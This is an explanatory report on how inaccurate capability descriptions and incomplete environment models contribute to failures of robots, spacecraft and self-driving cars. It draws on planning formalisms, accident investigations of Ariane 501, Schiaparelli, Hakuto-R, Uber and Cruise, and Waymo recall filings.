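# How inaccurate capability descriptions and incomplete environment models contribute to autonomous system failures

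## What capability descriptions and environment models are, and how they go wrong

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to reach a goal people have set. Examples include driverless taxis, planetary rovers, underwater survey vehicles and warehouse robots. To choose an action, the system needs information about its own abilities and its surroundings. People supply much of this information in advance, as lists of skills, maps, limits and rules, and the system adds what its sensors detect. If the information is wrong or incomplete, the system can fail even when it behaves exactly as its designers intended.

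A capability description is any statement of what a system can do and under what conditions. An environment model is how the system or its designers represent the world the system acts in: objects and their behavior, maps, and physical quantities and their ranges.

The order "open door, ride lift, hand over tray" assumes that a hospital delivery robot can do all three things. It also assumes that there is a door on the way, a lift that serves the right floor and somebody on the ward to take the tray. Even a perfect floor plan cannot replace a list of the robot's skills, or the reverse, because one shows where the fire doors are and the other shows whether the robot can push them open. Leveson (2026) makes the general point in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that any controller, human or automatic, issues commands based on a process model, its current picture of the thing it controls,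 which feedback keeps up to date. If the picture shows the lift at floor 2 when it is at floor 3, even a flawless controller will issue the wrong command.

### Who writes capability descriptions, and for whom

The strictest capability descriptions are written for a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a goal. The planner works from an action model, a machine-readable list of each action's preconditions and effects. A precondition is something that must be true before the action can work, and an effect is something the action makes true or false. As *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes, the planner represents a situation as the set of simple conditions, called predicates, that currently hold, such as "the book is on the table".

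This format goes back to STRIPS, a planner that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute wrote around 1970 for a wheeled robot nicknamed Shakey. Write *s* for the set of statements that are true now. Each action *a* has a list of preconditions pre(*a*), a list of additions add(*a*) and a list of deletions del(*a*). The planner may use *a* when every statement in pre(*a*) belongs to *s*, and it then expects the new situation

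(*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

that is, the old statements without the deletions and with the additions. Whatever appears on neither list stays as it was, a rule that Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, call the "STRIPS assumption". A simple action model for the delivery robot, leaving out the driving in between, might look like this.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
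| Open door | Robot is next to the door; door is closed | Door is open |
| Ride lift | Robot is at the lift; lift is at the robot's floor | Robot is on the ward's floor and no longer on the old one |
| Hand over tray | Robot is on the ward; tray is aboard | Nurse has the tray; tray is no longer aboard |

Real action models are often just as sparse. *LeanPlan* (2026) shows one from a standard planning benchmark about lifts. The only conditions for boarding are that the lift is at a given floor and the passenger is waiting there. The effect is that the passenger is aboard and no longer waiting. This is adequate for a benchmark, but for a robot with a tray it leaves out whether the robot fits, whether the lift is full and whether the doors stay open long enough.

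Many recent robots use a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data, as the planner. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu et al., 2026) surveys systems in which these models select and coordinate a robot's skills and revise their choices after feedback. The model may have extensive general knowledge about lifts, but it still depends on somebody's description of what this robot's "ride lift" skill does.

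Engineers also write capability descriptions for one another, though often too few. *Establishing Reliable Robot Behavior using Capability Analysis Tables* (Edwards, McGuire and Redfield, 2020) addresses the case of an engineer who inherits a robot with little documentation and cannot ask the person who built it. It proposes a spreadsheet that lists the inputs each basic behaviour needs. In the table for an early Roomba vacuum cleaner, the effect is that the wheels move, and the preconditions are that the battery has charge, the warning light is off, the software supplies a velocity and the robot has just come off its charger.

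Regulators read a much coarser description called an operational design domain (ODD). It sets out the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which a company has designed an automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which the robotaxi company filed with California's utilities commission, contains a complete ODD. It covers freeways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways, at all speed limits and all hours, in all rain and fog, within an area marked on two maps. It rules out driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice on the roadway. If a car meets conditions outside its limits, the driving system should bring it to a "minimal risk condition", for example by pulling over somewhere safe. An ODD gives the conditions for driving as a whole. It has no counterpart to an action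 model's effects, and does not describe what the car will do at a closed gate or a broken traffic light.

The manual that comes with a robot describes its capabilities. Pudu Robotics' *FlashBot User Manual* (2025) covers a delivery robot that rides lifts, much like the one in the example. The robot carries 10 kg per tray, climbs slopes of up to 8 degrees, crosses gaps of up to 3.5 cm and needs a passage 70 cm wide. Its obstacle avoidance may have blind spots. A product's name is also a capability description, but a nurse who reads "delivery robot" learns only that the machine delivers, not under what conditions.

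### Four errors in a capability description

The planner for the robot Shakey could include opening doors in its plans, even though Shakey could not open them. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) gave the planner descriptions of opening and closing doors, and noted that the routines behind them were "fictitious". In one test problem, the planner produced a plan for the robot to go to a closed door, open it and go through. This was harmless in a study of planning, because the researchers knew the robot lacked the ability. On a hospital robot, the same inaccurate description would produce a plan that looks complete but fails when the robot reaches a closed door.

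A description can also name a real ability but omit a condition for using it. The same paper describes going through a doorway in two ways. The version that explains the method requires only that the robot be in one of the rooms the doorway connects. The version for the experiments also requires that the door be open and the robot be next to it. A planner using the first version would plan a route through the doorway even if the door were closed.

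Missing preconditions are hard to foresee because they concern things that are nearly always true. *Experience-based Refinement of Task Planning Knowledge in Autonomous Robots* (Jazzaa, McCluskey and Peebles, 2025) gives an example from a railway maintenance laboratory. The action "unscrew bolt" requires that the robot is at the bolt and holding the tool, that the tool fits, and that the bolt is screwed in. When a bolt is greasy, the tool slips, because the action also needs a precondition that the model lacks, "bolt head is clean". The paper also explains why the usual remedy, making a new plan, may not help. If the fault is in the action model, a new plan will have the same fault. For the delivery robot, a likely missing precondition is the elevator control system, which the FlashBot's packing list marks as optional. If a hospital did without it but kept an unconditional "ride lift" in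 the action model, the robot would probably wait outside a lift that it cannot call.

In the table above, "hand over tray" has the effect "nurse has the tray". But on arrival the FlashBot only opens the compartment for that destination, and the nurse has to take the tray out. If nobody comes, the planner records the tray as delivered while it is still in the robot. Quartey similarly notes that a command to close the gripper is not enough evidence that the robot holds the book. When an action regularly fails to produce a listed effect, Fikes and colleagues see three possible repairs: remove the effect from the list, tighten the preconditions to the cases where the effect does occur, or change the routine until the description is true. They add that the problem arises only with real robots, since a simulated action does whatever its description lists.

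Finally, a description that was correct when written can go out of date. Wheels wear, a supplier swaps a sensor, or an update changes a speed limit. Pudu Robotics reserves the right to change its specifications without notice. Waymo may alter the operating limits of some or all of its cars at any time, and California requires it to submit a new passenger safety plan when a change in its operations would materially affect the old one. Leveson argues that accidents normally happen this way, when a deliberate or accidental change invalidates an assumption that the design's safety depended on.

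### Four gaps in an environment model

*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) gives an example of a robot whose environment model has three errors. The robot has to push three boxes together, but its model puts the first box in the wrong place, omits another box and lists a closed door as open. The robot drives towards the first box, bumps into the unknown one, backs off, photographs it and adds it to the model. It tries again, finds nothing where the first box should be, and corrects the box's location. The first box is already beside the second, so the robot skips a push. When it reaches the door and finds it closed, it corrects the model and plans a route through another room.

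Here the map was outdated, but the damage was small because the robot could discover each mistake by running into it and had the terms to record what it found. Neither condition is guaranteed, and driving into an open lift shaft would do far more damage than bumping into a box.

An environment model's vocabulary fails when it lacks a whole kind of object. In *UniPlan* (2026), a language model prepares the planning model for a mobile robot, and a setting determines whether the planning model includes doors. With the setting off, it must contain no doors, and movement depends only on which places connect. This simplification is sensible in a building without doors, but a robot that met a closed door in a hospital would have no way to record it. Sensor limits can produce the same gap. MiR's *General safety precautions*, written for an industrial transport robot, warns that the robot cannot reliably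 detect glass walls, descending stairs, overhangs above its laser scanner or pallets below the scanner. These features may be missing from the robot's model of the room even after it has passed them many times.

An environment model can include every object but omit how those objects behave. Fikes and Nilsson recall that STRIPS was built on the assumption that nothing changed except through the robot's own planned actions. A delivery robot that relies on this assumption opens a door, delivers its tray and expects the door to be open on the way back. Its model doesn't account for a porter shutting the door or visitors calling the lift away.

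The remaining problem is a quantity that lies outside the range everybody assumed. Suppose the hospital surveyed its lifts, found gaps of 2 to 3 cm between floor and car, and approved a robot that can cross gaps of up to 3.5 cm. An older lift in another wing has a 5 cm gap. The robot's wheel catches there, even though the model includes the lift and has its position and behaviour right.

### A limit of the robot or a fact about the floor

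The line between the two descriptions is less clear than these lists suggest. A developer can record "cannot cross wet floors" as a limit of the robot, or mark the corridor outside the kitchen as impassable on the map. In manuals, the choice can be arbitrary. Pudu Robotics puts the warning about liquid on the ground under instructions for the environment and the 3.5 cm gap under the robot's specifications, though both are about the floor the robot drives on. The *bellabot User manual*, for another delivery robot, lists wet ground among the places where using the robot is not recommended.

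In an early case, Shakey's action models had the planner check the statement PUSHABLE(box) before pushing a box. The world model stored this as a property of the box, but whether a box can be pushed depends just as much on who is pushing. *From Language to Action* (2026) reports a similar, more recent case, in which language models controlling a robot in a test environment took the order to put all the objects away literally and tried to shelve a large television, which the environment did not allow them to grab. A designer could fix this by adding "too big to grab" to the description of the television or "object must be small enough" to the description of the grab action.

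A ban written into the map will also stop next year's robot, even if that robot has better wheels. A precondition on the robot travels with the robot, but it works only if the map records whether floors are wet. The result also depends on how the planner treats missing information. Quartey notes that a map becomes "closed-world" when its user takes the recorded facts as complete and everything unrecorded as false. Under that rule, a robot will enter an unchecked corridor if its precondition is "floor is not wet" but not if it is "floor is dry", because the map records the floor as neither wet nor dry. Operators can also draw forbidden zones on the map around stairs the robot cannot detect, but a robot that has lost track of its position may drive into one, so MiR's manual calls for physical barriers.

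For these reasons, asking whether the two descriptions were adequate together is often more useful than arguing over which was at fault.

### When a wrong description is a contributing cause

An error in a description may be harmless. For example, the delivery robot's map may still show a bench that the hospital has removed, on a floor the robot never visits. An error counts as a contributing cause of a failure if the same system, working as built, would have acted differently had the description been right.

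An incomplete environment model contributed to a failure if a more complete one would have prevented it. This is true of a robot that slid on a wet floor but would have taken another corridor if its map had shown the water. A better map would not have prevented a wheel motor from seizing, or a programming error from sending the lift to floor 3 when the plan correctly specified floor 2. A planner can also make a bad choice with correct information. For example, it may pick a corridor that the model shows is crowded over one it shows is empty, because its scoring formula counts only distance.

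Applied too broadly, the test could cover every failure, since a seized motor also makes "can drive" untrue. The words "working as built" prevent this if "built" means built to specification, because a seized motor and a mistyped floor number are both departures from what the makers intended. Wear is a borderline case. A robot whose wheel has worn within the maker's tolerance is still working as built, so if it can no longer cross 3.5 cm, the figure in the manual needs correcting.

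Standards for road vehicles make a similar distinction. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) deals with hazards from insufficient specification or performance, and BSI, the British standards body, distinguishes it from the ISO 26262 series, which covers system failures. The ISO category is broader than description errors, since it includes a camera that performs too poorly even if its description is accurate. Leveson goes further and argues that software does not "fail" unless the computer running it does. She attributes most losses involving software to wrong or incomplete assumptions, or to conditions that nobody provided for.

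In a laboratory experiment, *LEAF* (2026) restarted fresh language-model agents from the same failed robot task with different amounts of information, from the bare fact of failure up to the hidden cause or the fix itself. When told the hidden cause, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 succeeded in 93 per cent of runs and the weaker Sonnet 5.5 in 61 per cent. Missing knowledge therefore accounted for most of the stronger model's failures. The weaker model often failed to carry out the repair even when told what was wrong, so its failures had a second cause that no description would have removed.

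*RoboQuest* (2026) classified the failures of three leading models by the first uncorrected error. Missing evidence was the largest category, at 38 to 41 per cent, and the same models carried out the physical skills reliably once they had the hidden information. Wrong decisions made up another 25 to 34 per cent. Correcting the environment model would presumably not have prevented many of these, because the evidence was already there. Investigators of a real crash cannot rerun the moments before impact with a corrected map, so they have to use logs, design documents and wreckage to argue whether the correction would have prevented it.

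## Accident investigations: spacecraft and self-driving cars

In five accidents involving a rocket, two landers and two self-driving cars, investigators had enough recorded data to reconstruct the failure step by step. They traced none of the crashes to a broken part, so the remaining question is whether a correct description would have changed the outcome.

### Ariane 501, 1996

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry board's report, traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which uses gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer to measure the rocket's orientation and movement. The rocket carried an active unit and a backup. Both ran the same software, which the project had reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

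Part of that software aligns the unit before lift-off, finding the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still on its pad. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that a countdown halted in its last seconds could resume without a new alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. Launch crews had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it because its countdown was different, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to alter software that worked. The alignment function therefore ran for roughly the first 40 seconds of Ariane 5's flight, still assuming that the rocket was on the pad.

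This did no harm until one of the program's results, the horizontal bias, grew too large. The software converted this value, which depends on horizontal velocity, from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. No Ariane 4 could reach that limit in the first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine. The backup unit's computer shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason and sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles to their full deflection to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the airflow and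 broke apart.

The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables whose conversion could overflow. They protected four but left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent and judged that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. For the horizontal bias, that was true only on Ariane 4. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked the judgement against the Ariane 5 trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification, which also gave no limits on the unit's use. The capability description therefore lacked a precondition, such as "horizontal velocity stays within the Ariane 4 range", and the environment model lacked the figures that would have shown the precondition to be false.

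No file on board contained the assumed range, so correcting it would have changed nothing in flight. The wrong range was a contributing cause only if the engineers would have acted on a correct one before launch. It seems fairly safe to assume they would have, because they had protected the variables they thought were at risk. Lions also concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. After the crash, simulations using the unit's software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

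The board named other causes too. In 1992 the project decided to use simulated units instead of real ones in its full-system tests. Lions accepted the technical arguments for this, but the decision removed one of the two main chances to find the error. Reviews involving all the major partners also missed it. The board also criticised a habit of designing only for random hardware failures. When a component breaks, it makes sense to shut it down and switch to an identical backup, but a backup with the same software will fail in the same way if the fault is in the software. The board formally concluded that specification and design errors in the software had caused the loss. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Le Lann (1996) treated the same flight as a case study in system engineering.

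### Schiaparelli, 2016

The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Mars lander Schiaparelli on 19 October 2016 after another quantity exceeded its expected range. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the inquiry board's report, reconstructs the descent from the data the lander transmitted.

The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound. As it filled, the lander swung beneath it much more violently than simulations had predicted, and for a moment it turned too fast for its rotation sensor to measure. The sensor raised a flag to show that it was "saturated", meaning at the end of its range. While the flag was up, the guidance software added up the rotation as if the lander were turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. As a result, the software's estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees,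 or almost upside down.

The engineers had expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds. Before the flight, their simulations had produced rotation rates above 150 degrees per second. At about that rate, 15 milliseconds of false rotation adds only two or three degrees of error, while an error of 165 degrees takes about a second to build up.

For most of the next minute the error had no effect, and the lander descended normally. Then its radar switched on and correctly measured the distance *r* to the ground along the lander's axis. To convert this into an altitude *h*, the software used the angle *θ* between that axis and the vertical:

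*h* = *r* cos *θ*.

The lander was hanging nearly straight down, so the true value of *θ* was close to zero. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so using that angle would give a lander 4 km above Mars a calculated altitude of almost 4 km below the surface.

No onboard check rejected a negative altitude. A consistency check detected that the radar and the guidance estimate disagreed, but after five seconds the software used the radar data anyway, because landing without it was impossible. The software also kept using the wrong orientation. Almost immediately, the lander began the steps meant for low altitude, releasing its parachute and firing its thrusters two seconds later. The software switched the thrusters off based on the lander's total energy, kinetic plus potential. The large negative altitude made that total negative, so they stopped after 3 seconds instead of the 30 given in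 ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. Schiaparelli fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground 34 seconds later at roughly 150 metres per second.

The environment model left out how a parachute's open area pulses at supersonic speed. The board found that this effect alone could explain the high rotation rates. The sensor's capability description also gave the wrong duration for its saturation flag. Tolker-Nielsen writes that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, as described. The contributing-cause test instead considers what would have happened if the description had matched the actual sensor. The landing would probably have succeeded in that case too, since engineers who knew the true duration could have shortened it or programmed the guidance software to ignore saturated readings. A better parachute model would probably also have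 helped, since the project's failure to plan for saturation came from not expecting such fast rotation.

The board also blamed the management of subcontractors. Nobody recorded the flag's duration when the sensor was delivered or later tested how the sensor behaved in saturation, and the main contractor wrote the mathematical model of the sensor instead of leaving it to the supplier. The project was short of money throughout and dropped its duplicate electronics as a result. Launch opportunities for Mars come only every 26 months, and the board thought pressure to meet the 2016 date had encouraged shortcuts in fault handling.

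### Hakuto-R Mission 1, 2023

Schiaparelli's software combined a correct radar reading with a wrong estimate. The software on the Moon lander Hakuto-R Mission 1 discarded a correct reading and kept a wrong estimate, according to an analysis by the lander's operator, the Tokyo company ispace (2023).

The lander estimated its altitude from motion sensors and compared the result with a laser rangefinder. SpaceNews reported from the company's briefing that the two matched until the lander passed over the rim of Atlas Crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 km and the measured altitude suddenly rose by the same amount. The software was designed to treat any altitude reading too far from the lander's own estimate as a sensor failure, so it rejected the rangefinder's readings from then on.

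The lander finished its planned braking upright and descending at less than 1 metre per second. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending at about the same speed and would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the surface. When the fuel ran out, it fell and struck the Moon at more than 100 metres per second.

Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said at the briefing that the company deliberately chose the filter to protect the lander against a sensor hardware failure. That was reasonable for the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. But after the critical design review in February 2021, ispace moved the landing to Atlas Crater to make the mission more valuable to itself and its customers. Its landing simulations did not adequately include the terrain on the new approach. Leveson believes that changes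 like the move to Atlas Crater contribute to most accidents.

This case meets the test for a contributing cause. If the model had included the crater rim, the jump in measured altitude would have matched the expected altitude, or the engineers would have seen in simulation that the filter rejected good data. The other cause was a management decision to change the landing site without repeating enough of the testing. Draper, an American company, wrote the software, but ispace accepted the blame because Draper had worked to ispace's requirements. The evidence is weaker than for the two European accidents because it comes from a short statement by ispace, which described this explanation as the most likely one.

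All three space accidents involved a rule or check that its designers had written to handle broken hardware. Ariane's two inertial units shut down although both were working. Hakuto-R's filter rejected readings from a working rangefinder. Schiaparelli's designers had considered that the radar might be faulty but not that the orientation estimate might be wrong. When a sensor reading conflicts with a model, either could be wrong, but these designs allowed only for a faulty sensor.

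### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal accident investigator, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

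The car was driving itself at 45 mph (72 km/h) when its software first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact and about 100 metres away. The software classified her first as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the software reset its tracking each time the class changed. It needed a series of positions to calculate her direction and speed, so without the earlier ones it could not establish that she was walking into the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was already partly in the lane, the software treated her as a stationary obstacle and planned to steer around her. It then reclassified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course, which made the plan useless.

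By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had detected an imminent collision, but braking within the system's specified limits could no longer prevent it. The design ruled out emergency braking that would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the human operator to take over. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

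According to Smart Cities Dive, the NTSB found that Uber had not programmed the car to react to people crossing away from crosswalks, so the software's environment model was incomplete. It was a poor assumption that people would cross only at crosswalks on that road. The nearest one was 380 feet (116 metres) away, and the central reservation had a decorative brick cross that looked like a path, although there were signs against crossing there. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. Uber could have studied the spot in advance, since it lay on a fixed 11.2-mile test loop that the car was driving for the second time that evening.

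Fortune (2019) reports that Uber changed the software after the crash and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is the company's estimate, but it is plausible because the old version detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. On that evidence, the old version's wrong description of her and her movement was a contributing cause.

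Yet the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. The NTSB's list of contributing causes included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed, as did Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

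Uber's staffing and equipment decisions had removed other protections. Less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It could review the operators' behavior but rarely did. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking during self-driving, without fully replacing their functions.

The NTSB reasoned that a system under development will have gaps, so safety depends on what protects people when a gap appears. Uber's main protection was an operator, but the description of the operator as someone who would keep watching the road was also wrong. Correcting either description might have saved Herzberg's life.

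### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. The car stopped, then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash. In Exponent's timeline, time zero is the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian.

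| Time in seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph; the Cruise car is doing 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | The pedestrian separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to steer and brake, from 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | It comes to a first stop |
| +1.83 | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
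| +5.8 | A mismatch between wheel rotations triggers an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Before the first impact, the software had correctly identified both the pedestrian and the Nissan. It predicted a path for each and checked whether that path would cross the Cruise car's. It did not consider that the two might collide with each other. Exponent called this a contributing factor, but thought the Cruise car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. A human driver, who typically needs 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, would probably have hit her as well.

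Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have been just early enough for the self-driving car to avoid the pedestrian. The Nissan had struck her about 2.1 seconds before that, so a car programmed to brake for a collision in the next lane might have stopped in time. The lack of this behaviour is therefore a possible contributing cause of the self-driving car's first impact with her.

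The evidence on what happened next is much clearer. After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based partly on which side of the car had been hit, which it worked out from the object's last tracked position. But the pedestrian was lying on the road, and the car's lidars (laser sensors that measure distance) could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The tracked position was wrong, and the software recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but for a side impact the car was to pull over in the outermost lane.

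The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map labelled the edge of that lane wrongly, so the software did not treat the position as a suitable place to stop and drove on. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because one rear wheel had not turned in step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

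The Cruise car acted as it did after the impact because its software had the pedestrian's position wrong. Unlike in Tempe, unstable labels were not to blame. The software had classified the pedestrian only intermittently, but Cruise had programmed the car to respond to a collision with any unclassified object as if it were a person.

Exponent called the car's mistaken detection of a side impact the root cause of the dragging and the map error a contributing factor. Both count under the contributing-cause test because correcting either would probably have kept the car where it was. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. In a filing quoted by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, Cruise stated that the updated car would have remained stationary.

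The pullover can also be read as an action missing the precondition "nobody is under the car". Exponent noted that an alert human driver would have been aware of an impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

### How far the findings reach

Investigations like these are very good at showing how a failure happened. Crash statistics would not have shown that a mislabelled lane edge helped to restart the Cruise car, or that Schiaparelli's thrusters stopped because a cosine in its altitude calculation was negative.

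Accident investigations cannot show how common such errors are. Ariane 4 flew with the same unprotected conversion and never failed because of it, so no accident report on Ariane 4 would have mentioned it. Tolker-Nielsen remarks that if Schiaparelli's flag had been short enough for a successful landing, the other root causes would probably never have been found. An unknown number of successful missions may contain errors just as serious. Accidents studied this closely are also unusual, because they were fatal, expensive or politically important. The San Francisco crash was the first in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian, after more than five million miles of driving, and one event is very weak evidence of a rate.

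The causes that investigators name depend partly on what they have been asked to examine. The NTSB examined Uber's management and found causes there. In San Francisco, Exponent's assignment excluded Cruise's safety culture and overall safety systems, and Quinn Emanuel left the assessment of the cars' safety to engineers. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators for Cruise's failure to inform regulators properly about the dragging. Neither firm investigated whether bad management had allowed cars onto the road with the map error or the faulty collision logic. Exponent also relied on data that Cruise supplied. Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

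An error also looks much more obvious once people know that it led to a crash. Ariane's reviewers had to find one unprotected variable in a programme where, as Lions acknowledges, reviews dealt with thousands of problems and potential failures. Hakuto-R's filter looks like a blunder because the rangefinder was working, but the same filter might have saved the lander if the rangefinder had broken over a flat plain.

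The statements by Uber and Cruise that their new software would have prevented their crashes have a similar weakness. Their engineers knew which sequence of events the changes had to handle. If the new software handles that sequence, this is good evidence that the old software contributed to the crash, but weak evidence that the new software would handle a different sequence.

Asking what information people had, or could easily have obtained, before an accident helps limit hindsight. The Ariane, ispace and Schiaparelli errors were avoidable with knowledge available at the time. The Ariane partners discussed the trajectory data and agreed to leave it out. ispace chose the new landing site itself. NASA's earlier flights and wind tunnel tests indicated that a parachute like Schiaparelli's would behave violently at that speed.

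The Cruise crash is harder to judge, because few engineers would have foreseen another car throwing a pedestrian into the lane and only one leg being visible to the lidars. But it would have been enough to consider that somebody might be under the car after any collision.

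## Recall filings from a robotaxi fleet, 2024 to 2026

Recall filings are much less detailed than an investigation of a single accident, but a series of them from one company shows which gaps appear in the same system over several years and what the company does about them. A manufacturer that recalls a product for a safety defect in the United States has to describe the defect and the remedy in a report to NHTSA. Waymo filed at least eight such reports about its driving software between February 2024 and November 2026.

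| Filed | Situation | Vehicles | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Pickup truck on tow at an angle | 444 | Software update |
| June 2024 | Utility pole in an alley | 672 | Software and map update |
| May 2025 | Gates and chains | 1,212 | Software update |
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads with higher speed limits | 3,791 | Avoiding such roads when flooding is likely |
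| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Staying off freeways |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Staying off freeways |
| November 2026 | Police directing traffic by hand | 4,488 | Software update |

Waymo owns the cars and fixes them with software updates, so they don't need to go to a garage. In several cases, it updated the software before it filed the recall. The vehicle numbers include every car with the affected software, so they mostly track the growth of the fleet and are a poor measure of how many cars showed the fault.

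Waymo left the report form's field for the cause of the defect empty for all four recalls from May 2025 to June 2026, so the evidence on causes comes from the company's descriptions of the defects, some of which are vague.

### What the software got wrong

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so it straddled two lanes. Waymo said the software detected the pickup but predicted its movement wrongly because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions. A correct prediction would have kept both cars clear, so this error in the environment model meets the test for a contributing cause.

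The following May, a car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo said that the software had given the pole too low a "damage score", a rating of the harm a collision with an object would cause, and that the map did not show a hard road edge there. The environment model included the pole, but with the wrong score. Waymo corrected both the scoring and the map, and either correction alone would probably have prevented the crash.

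Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with barriers such as gates and chains between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. It attributes them to how the software detected the barrier "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". That wording makes it impossible to tell whether the cars missed the barriers, which would be a fault in the environment model, or detected them and responded wrongly. The 16 collisions could easily include both. Waymo had already identified the problem when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, but the final software release did not reach the whole fleet until 26 December. The company stated only that this release had "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions.

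American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and holding out a stop arm. Waymo's cars stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on too early. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had long contained features to keep the car from blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, it sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way, and the car drove past the bus to get out of the way.

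The calculation was an error in the environment model, and without it the car would have stayed where it was. But the rule was also wrong, because a car that really is blocking a school bus must still wait while children cross. In action-model terms, "move out of the way" lacked the precondition "the stop arm is not out". Waymo changed the rule so that clearing the way no longer took priority over waiting. The faulty rule had apparently been harmless until an update to another part of the software exposed it, much as Ariane 4's software was harmless until it flew on a different rocket.

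Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions. The behaviour probably does not account for every passed bus, because Waymo's engineers found it while analysing an "increased" rate of such events, which implies that some cars had passed school buses before the August release. Michigan Public (2025) reported that by early December the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases on its own, including one in which a student was still in the road.

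The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The environment model included the hazard, but the software lacked the right response to it. A more exact model might still have helped, since the software had classified the water only as "potentially" impassable. But a car should stop when it cannot determine whether it can get through a flood, and a more detailed model would not produce that response.

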